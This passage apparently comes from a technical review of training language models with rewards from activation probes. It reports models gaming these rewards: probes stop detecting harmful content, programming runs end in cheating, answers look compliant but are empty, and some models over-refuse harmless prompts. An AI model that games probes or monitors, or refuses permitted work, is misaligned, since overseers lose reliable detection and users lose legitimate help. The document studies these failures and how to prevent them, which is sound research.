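But the evidence for the effect is weak. The test used only about 97 unfinished answers, so the difference of 8.3 points has a standard error of about 6. Most of that difference comes from the random direction, which lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, while the probe direction raised it by only 1.6. In the test of the second direction, on the same trained model, another random vector of the same strength gave 25.8% accuracy, slightly above the probe direction's 25.3%. At strength 2, the probe direction did worse than the random one. Detecting a true difference of 8 points with 80% probability would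 take roughly 400 prompts per direction, and preferably many random directions instead of one.

The lack of any effect before training is also limited evidence, because the vector changed only one token's activation and later tokens could still use the activations on all the reasoning before it. Accuracy is a coarse measure, since a model can choose different words and still reach the same answer. The KL divergence over all later tokens would detect smaller effects.

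Steering along w doesn't test the shift that training produced, either. Because w may have both a read and an unread part, steering along it can change the text even if the shift lies only along the unread part. After training, one should also add the measured δ to the frozen copy's activations, as in the perturbation test, and compare the output with that of the unchanged frozen copy.

### Judge the text without the readout

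The last check is to have a judge other than the readout assess the model's answers. The program that checks equations is enough for Countdown, but a person or a model with web search has to look up the claims in a biography. The judge should see answers from before and after training in random order and should not use the trained model's activations.

A single score may not show what has changed. In the harmfulness experiments, updated probes lowered the average harmfulness of the answers, but at the selected checkpoints at most 1% were open refusals. The model often changed the subject, as with the recipe, or gave an answer that looked compliant but contained no usable instructions. A large share of the answers, particularly from Mistral, were repetitive or garbled. Part of the drop in harmfulness therefore came from the model giving useless answers. The researchers found this by filtering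 out the repetitive or garbled text and having a language model sort the remaining answers into categories.

The same method did better on honesty. Qwen3-14B answered 100 prompts that pressured it to contradict its stated beliefs. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single updated linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with several linear probes per layer. The answers stayed coherent, and the model now challenged false premises or admitted facts it had previously concealed. New probes still detected dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. These runs used probes at 16 layers instead of one, so a shift at a single layer would not have satisfied all the probes, but it is unclear how much the extra layers contributed.

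#### Rewards that combine the probe with a check

Yeung and Ramaswamy also proposed three ways to use the Countdown probe with the exact check, and tested two of them. All three require a task with an exact check.

In one design, the reward was the probe's estimate multiplied by the score from the check. A wrong answer scores at most 0.1 on the check, so its reward cannot exceed 0.1 even if the probe gives it 1. After 100 updates, the first answer was correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for training on the check alone. The difference was not significant in an analysis with one answer per problem (p ≈ 0.18), but accuracy did not collapse. Drift can still raise the reward for correct answers, because moving the probe's estimate from 0.5 to 1 doubles a correct answer's reward.

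Another design used the probe to select answers. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and the update used only the four with the highest probe scores, with the exact check as their reward. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, again not a significant gain. But the model's behaviour clearly changed, since the average number of answers it gave per attempt fell from 1.83 to 0.91.

The third design, which they programmed but did not test, uses the probe to calculate the baseline that a policy gradient subtracts from each reward. For each answer, the baseline is the average probe score of the other answers in its group. Because this baseline does not depend on the answer itself, it leaves the expected update unchanged, so training still rewards answers only for their results on the exact check.

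Yeung and Ramaswamy did not measure drift in either of their experiments. The results show that an exact check can keep a probe from ruining the answers, but not whether the probe stays reliable.

### Read the results together

No single check is enough to tell what happened, but some combinations of results are fairly clear. The table covers cases where the readout's score has risen and a high score is good. "Large" drift means drift larger than in the comparison model.

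| Drift on the same text | Refitted probe | Independent judge | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Still separates | Better | Training changed the behaviour as intended |
| Little | Still separates | Same or worse | The new text exploits mistakes in the readout |
| Large | Still separates | Same | The activations shifted, and the readout's old scale or direction no longer applies |
| Large | Still separates | Better | Both changed, so the readout needs recalibration before further use |
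| Large | No longer separates | Same | The concept is harder to read at this layer, and other probes may fail too |

The fixed probe in the harmfulness experiments belongs in the third row. The Countdown answers look most like the second row, but drift wasn't measured, so the activations may have shifted too. The programming runs that ended in cheating fit two rows, because the text and the activations both changed in ways that lowered the probe's score.

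Layer comparisons and steering help most with the third row. If adding the measured shift to the frozen copy barely changes the copy's output, the later layers are only weakly sensitive to the shift. If it changes the copy's output a lot, but the trained model still writes much the same text as before training, the trained model's later layers have probably learned to compensate.

None of the three studies measured how much of the shift lay in the downstream null space. For a small shift, one can calculate how strongly the later layers read it compared with an average direction:

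relative sensitivity = (δᵀGδ / ‖δ‖²) / (tr(G) / d)

Here tr(G) is the sum of the eigenvalues of G, so tr(G)/d is the average value of vᵀGv for a random unit vector v. The result is 0 for an unread shift and about 1 for a shift in a typical direction. In the earlier four-dimensional example, it is 1.8 for a shift along w and 0.007 for the optimal shift at λ = 0.01. A value near zero on real text, together with a large rise in the score, would be direct evidence that training had found the kind of shift the geometry predicts.

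## Limit the shift

Shifting the activations raises the reward only if the reward depends on the activations of the model being trained. Some remedies remove that dependence, while others change the readout direction w or penalize large shifts. Researchers have trained models with some of these remedies, but the rest follow only from the calculations in earlier sections.

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence |
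|---|---|---|
| Detach the score | Removes the activation term, but the score can still drift | Tested |
| Score a frozen copy | Removes the activation term and keeps drift out of the reward | Tested |
| Retrain the probe during the run | Moves w and b to follow the activations | Tested |
| Combine several probes | Replaces w with an average | Tested on toxicity, one seed |
| Penalise distance from the frozen copy's activations | Raises λ | Derived only |
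| Score only directions that later layers read | Removes the unread part of w | Derived only, as a reward |
| Read at several layers | Requires one shift to satisfy several readouts | Used in training, but not compared with a single layer |

### Score a frozen copy

If a frozen copy of the model computes the reward, a given text gets the same score throughout training. Prasad and colleagues' method, RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), relies on this. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT on prompts that ask for long factual answers.

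Four probes read the frozen copy's activations, at layer 20 or at layers 20 and 30 together. The first marks the factual claims in an answer, and the second estimates the probability that each claim is false. When the estimate reaches 0.7, the model in training receives a separate prompt about that claim and writes a short passage that keeps, retracts or corrects it. The third probe scores retractions, and the fourth scores corrections.

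Before the probe's score counted toward the reward, a judge with the frozen weights checked that the passage was readable and specific. An unreadable passage received a reward of −0.2, and a vague one received 0. For passages that passed both checks, the code clipped the probe's score to between 0.1 and 0.95, so a score above 0.95 brought no extra reward.

Training took 360 steps and compared 32 passages per claim. The output KL penalty had a weight of 0.02, and every 192 steps the researchers replaced its reference model with the current one. After the first replacement, the penalty no longer compared the model with its starting point, though the copy that computed the rewards stayed fixed throughout.

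The trained model, together with the probes and the best of 32 passages for each flagged claim, produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. This total has three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the model itself, which made about 15.8 false claims per answer instead of 17.5.
- 35 points came from inserting the passages into the answer, which made the text after them more accurate.
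- 13 points came from the claims that the passages corrected or retracted.

Only the 10 points remain when the trained model runs without the probes. The untrained model already made about 31% fewer false claims under the same procedure with one passage per claim.

#### What the result says about representations

Prasad and colleagues conclude that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". Their main evidence is that the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. When the probes were used to choose the best of 32 passages, the rates of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same whether the probes were applied to the original model's activations or the trained model's.

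This test would miss a uniform shift because the choice of passage depends only on the order of the 32 scores, which would stay the same if every score rose by 3. The probe that flags false claims is a better check because it uses a fixed threshold. Based on the counts in the paper, it caught about 62% of the false claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's. However, the reward did not come from that probe's score.

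The design also gave the model no direct incentive to change its activations. The results show that the probes still worked after 360 steps of training on text, but not that training would favour better behaviour over a shift if the model's own activations determined the reward. Prasad and colleagues say that further optimisation might change the outcome.

### Compare freezing with detaching

Detaching the score removes the activation term without needing a second model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* compares this with freezing and with differentiating through the probe, using the same two models as the earlier harmfulness experiments. After 50 updates with a gradient through the probe, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64. When the same probe supplied a detached reward, its AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. A reward from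 a frozen copy gave much the same result.

Another test isolates the gradient's effect more cleanly. The researchers started with a loss computed on the frozen copy, so the loss could affect the trained model only through that model's token probabilities. They then added a loss that differentiated through a fixed probe on the trained model's activations. Adding this second loss lowered the original probe's AUC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.

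On the forbidden-file task, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 with the gradient and to between 0.87 and 0.90 without it. The harmfulness runs had only one seed per setting, while the file runs had three, but the effect went in the same direction on both tasks.

So detaching provided most of the protection in these short runs, but it doesn't guarantee protection because the code still reads activations that change between updates. In the programming experiments described earlier, activations drifted even though no gradient passed through the probe. Reading activations from a frozen copy of the model prevents this drift from affecting the reward.

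Scoring with a frozen model requires an extra forward pass and usually a second set of weights. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that many runs already hold a frozen reference model for the KL penalty, so scoring with it needs no extra memory. This doesn't hold if the run replaces its reference model, as RLFR did. If the run trains only LoRA adapters, switching them off recovers the original model.

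That paper also tests adding a learned function of the prompt and answer embeddings to the reward. The trained model won 90.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of answers to instructions, when the encoder that produced the embeddings was frozen, and 87.1% when the encoder changed during training. This supports freezing, but the lower score could come from a less stable reward rather than from training that exploited the encoder's drift.

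### What a frozen copy leaves open

The text term remains, so training can still push the model toward text that misleads the probe. In longer harmfulness runs, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* trained Mistral for 400 updates and Llama for 1,000 with a frozen reader. The harmfulness score stayed at 0.01, and the original probe still had an AUC of about 0.85 on both trained models. But checking the probe alone would not have shown that the answers had become moral lectures or chains of refusals that ran to the 256-token limit, or that the models answered only 40% and 58% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

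RLFR had a smaller problem of the same kind, because keeping a flagged claim never earned a positive reward. The detector sometimes flagged true claims by mistake. Before training, the model kept about 29% to 43% of these claims, depending on the seed, but after 360 steps it kept none. The overall result was still an improvement, because the detector made only about 1.3 such mistakes per answer.

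How the readout combines tokens also matters. In early experiments, Wong and colleagues found that training easily evaded probes that used the average activation or the last token, because the answers grew longer. A probe that weighted tokens by attention depended less on length. A readout is therefore worth testing on long and short versions of the same answer before it is used as a reward.

A frozen reader can also become less reliable as training changes the model. The trained model may write text unlike the probe's training data, and its representation of a claim may differ from the frozen copy's. *EDIT* (2026) checks for the second problem in a model that grades students' answers. A frozen copy estimates the mark at each step of the model's reasoning, and training rewards steps that keep this estimate near the correct mark. On 200 test answers, the trained model's estimates had a mean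 KL divergence of 0.026 from the frozen copy's, so the copy was still a good proxy for the trained model, at least for marks.

If the frozen copy and the model in training drift apart, one can freeze a newer copy, but it will include any shift that has accumulated. Refitting the probe on the new copy's activations for the saved labelled texts removes a uniform shift from the scores, and fresh labels on the model's recent answers can correct for new kinds of text.

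### Retrain or combine probes

Retraining a probe on the current model changes w and b but leaves the activation term in place. In the harmfulness experiments described earlier, retraining the probe was enough to make training change the model's answers. It requires labelled texts and repeated passes through the current model.

Retraining the probe too often may push the concept into a form that a linear probe can't read. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* tests this in a small residual network by repeatedly removing the direction that carries an unwanted feature. When the researchers updated that direction at intervals of 20 steps or more, the feature returned in a form that a linear probe could read. At intervals of 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the feature's variance, but a nonlinear probe explained 99%, and the network still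 used the feature to make predictions. The experiment used a toy network with one seed and removed a feature instead of rewarding a score, but it is still a reason to include a nonlinear probe among the checks.

#### The toxicity experiments

Wehner and Fritz tested retraining and combining probes on Gemma-3-1B. They trained each probe on 500 answers, using the average activation at layer 20. The supervised runs that used a probe passed a gradient through it, while the preference runs used scores computed before training. The "held-out" probes were not used in the model's training, and the "retrained" probes were trained on the model's activations after it.

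| Run | Toxic answers | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no probe in the loss | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
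| Preference, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

At the start, 22% to 23% of the model's answers were toxic, and using ten probes reduced that share no more than using one. In the supervised runs, retrained probes separated toxic answers from the rest about as well as they did when the model was trained without a probe. Wehner and Fritz therefore consider an ensemble largely unnecessary if the probe can be retrained.

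In the preference runs, ten probes did preserve detection better than one. The lowest AUCs came from the run that used a text classifier and no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing answers by probe score rewards the model for keeping the features that the probe uses. However, they ran only one seed and tested toxicity on only 100 prompts, so the difference between 14% and 15% is a single answer and means nothing. An AUC can also be noisy when few toxic answers remain.

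They also compared ways of combining ten probes in supervised training. Averaged over four penalty strengths, cycling through the probes in a fixed order gave 35% toxic answers, while averaging their estimates and picking one probe at random for each batch both gave 39%. These gaps are small for tests with 100 prompts.

#### Why an ensemble helps only so much

The average of several linear scores is also a linear score, and its w is the average of their directions. Training can therefore raise it with a shift, just as it can raise a single probe's score. An ensemble helps if later layers use the part that the probes share.

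The ten toxicity probes had an average cosine of 0.25 with each other. Suppose each is a unit vector with a common part of length 0.5 and a random part of its own. Averaging keeps the common part but shrinks the random part from 0.87 to 0.27, so the common part makes up 77% of the average's squared length, up from 25% for a single probe. If later layers respond only to the common part, the smallest shift that raises a unit-length readout by c without affecting those layers grows from 1.15c for a single probe to 2.1c for the average.

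A stricter reward could use the lowest of m such scores, so that a shift has to raise all of them. The shortest shift that raises every score by c has length

c / √(0.25 + 0.75/m)

This is 1.75c for ten probes and at most 2c for any number. None of this helps if all the probes have the same unread part, for example because every training set contained the same accidental correlation.

### Penalise distance from the frozen copy's activations

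An activation anchor adds ½κ‖δ‖² to the loss, where δ is the difference between the trained model's activations and the frozen copy's on the same text. This raises λ in the earlier formula, where λ = κ/β, so training can no longer shift activations without limit along an unread direction.

The table uses the four-dimensional example with β = 1. A shift's net gain is how much it raises the score minus both penalties. The last column is for correcting the birth year, as explained below.

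| κ | Rise in the score from the best shift | Change in output for a rise of 2 (nats) | Net gain from the shift | Net gain from correcting the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.9 | 0.07 | 6.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.14 | 1.36 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 1.24 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 3.45 | 0.04 | −1.53 |

As κ grows, the best shift turns towards w. At κ = 10, raising the score by 2 with this shift changes the output by 3.45 nats, close to the 4.43 nats for a shift straight along w.

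The anchor does not distinguish a shift that only raises the score from one that the model needs to write something better. As calculated earlier, raising the probability of the right birth year from 10% to 90% adds 2.4 to the average score and changes the output by 1.76 nats. Suppose the model is choosing between two years and makes this change by shifting the activation before the year along the first direction, where G has eigenvalue 4. The shift has to be 0.66 long, so the anchor subtracts 0.22κ from the gain.

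In this example, training favors the shift over the correction when the anchor is weak, but favors the correction at κ = 1. At κ = 10, a correction of this size no longer gives a net gain. In a real run, the useful range of κ is unknown and may not exist, so one would have to try several values and judge the text independently.

The anchor could also apply only to the tokens that the readout scores. It would then hold the activations on the year itself but let the activation just before the year change. If later text depends on the activations on the year, the anchor would still hinder some useful changes.

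An anchor requires the frozen copy's activations on every text. Computing the frozen copy's score from them takes almost no extra compute, and that score is the better reward. It exactly equals the trained model's score minus the representation drift. The anchor is therefore mainly useful in addition to that reward, when someone wants the original probe to keep working on the trained model. It must also be a differentiable term in the loss. If the code only subtracts it from a detached reward, no gradient moves the activations back toward the frozen copy's.

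A cutoff on activation length can't replace a limit on the shift. The harmfulness experiments in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* excluded tokens from training once their activations were more than twice the original model's median length. Training through the probe made activations longer and eventually pushed tokens past that cutoff. Training then no longer corrected those tokens, and the measured loss could be low simply because it excluded them.

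### Score only what later layers read

If the unread part of w allows the score to rise without changing the output, one can remove that part. Let the columns of U be the eigenvectors of the average sensitivity matrix Ḡ whose eigenvalues are at least g₀. The projected readout direction is

w_R = UUᵀw

Here w_R leaves out weakly read directions as well as unread ones. If the same small shift on every text raises the new score by c, it changes the output by at least

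½ g₀ c² / ‖w_R‖²

on average. The shift needs a component of length c/‖w_R‖ or more within the retained directions, and each of them contributes at least g₀ to the change.

With g₀ = 0.5, the four-dimensional readout becomes (0.7, 0.5, 0, 0). Raising this score by 2 changes the output by at least 5.4 nats, however long the shift is. With the original readout, the shift for λ = 0.01 changed the output by only 0.07 nats.

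The projection discards information that helped the probe. Refitting the probe within the retained directions is usually better than keeping the old weights, which may rely on the discarded directions. The probes in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* lost only about 3 percentage points of accuracy when restricted to responsive directions, but the paper did not use them as rewards.

The bound also assumes that the later layers stay the same. During training, they could stop using the first direction or learn to cancel any shift along it. A shift of 2/0.7 = 2.9 along that direction would then raise the projected score by 2 without changing the output. A KL penalty on the output can train the later layers to compensate like this. Freezing every layer after the readout prevents this but leaves fewer weights to learn the intended behaviour. Even then, Ḡ can change as the activations change,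 and a shift that differs between texts can use directions that affect the output on some texts but not others.

Recomputing Ḡ during training would help, but it takes many passes through the later layers. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* shows how a fixed direction can become out of date. The researchers penalised a bird-image classifier for relying on the background, along a direction measured at the start of training. Training then moved the background information to directions the penalty did not cover. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps raised accuracy on the hardest group of pictures from about 85% to 95%. The penalty acted on what the classifier used, not on a readout's score, so the experiment supports only the point about fixed directions.

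### Read at several layers

A shift at layer a reaches a later layer b as Aδ, where A is the Jacobian of the layers between. If the reward adds the two scores, it rises by

(w_a + Aᵀw_b)·δ

For that shift, the two readouts act as a single direction at layer a, so the calculation of the smallest shift applies without change. This combined direction can still have an unread part.

Using the lower of the two scores is stricter, because both have to rise. If the layers in between do not respond to the shift, it reaches layer b unchanged, and the shortest shift that raises two unit-length readouts with cosine r by c each has length c√(2/(1 + r)), or 1.41c when they are perpendicular. Raising sixteen perpendicular readouts by c each would take a shift of length 4c. A wide stream may still have plenty of room for that shift, but raising all the scores is much harder if the layers in between remove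 or rotate it.

No one has directly tested either version. Two of the four RLFR probes read layers 20 and 30 together, but Prasad and colleagues did not compare the drift of these probes with that of single-layer probes on a model scored by its own activations. Wong and colleagues used only the most accurate of their five probes in the reward. The drift was concentrated near that probe's layer, so a reward that also required low scores from the later probes might have been harder to evade.

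The probes left out of the reward proved useful as a check. Adding them to the reward would have lost that benefit, so it makes sense to keep at least one layer out. This check can fail when a gradient passes through the readout. In the harmfulness runs of *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, training through a probe at layer 19 damaged the original probes from about layer 6 onward, including those at layers not included in the loss.

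### Order of choice

For someone designing a reward of this kind, the evidence supports the following order:

1. If the task has an exact check, use that as the reward, or multiply the readout by it.
2. Otherwise, score a frozen copy. Add a check on readability and usefulness, test whether length alone changes the score, and have an independent judge read the answers throughout training.
3. If a frozen copy is too expensive to run at every step, detach the score and use a policy gradient. Load the original model at regular intervals to measure drift on saved texts.
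4. If the training method has to differentiate through the readout, retrain the probe as the model changes, and keep linear and nonlinear probes at other layers for checking.
5. Treat activation anchors, projected readouts and rewards from several layers as additions to test in a small run, with the same run without them for comparison.
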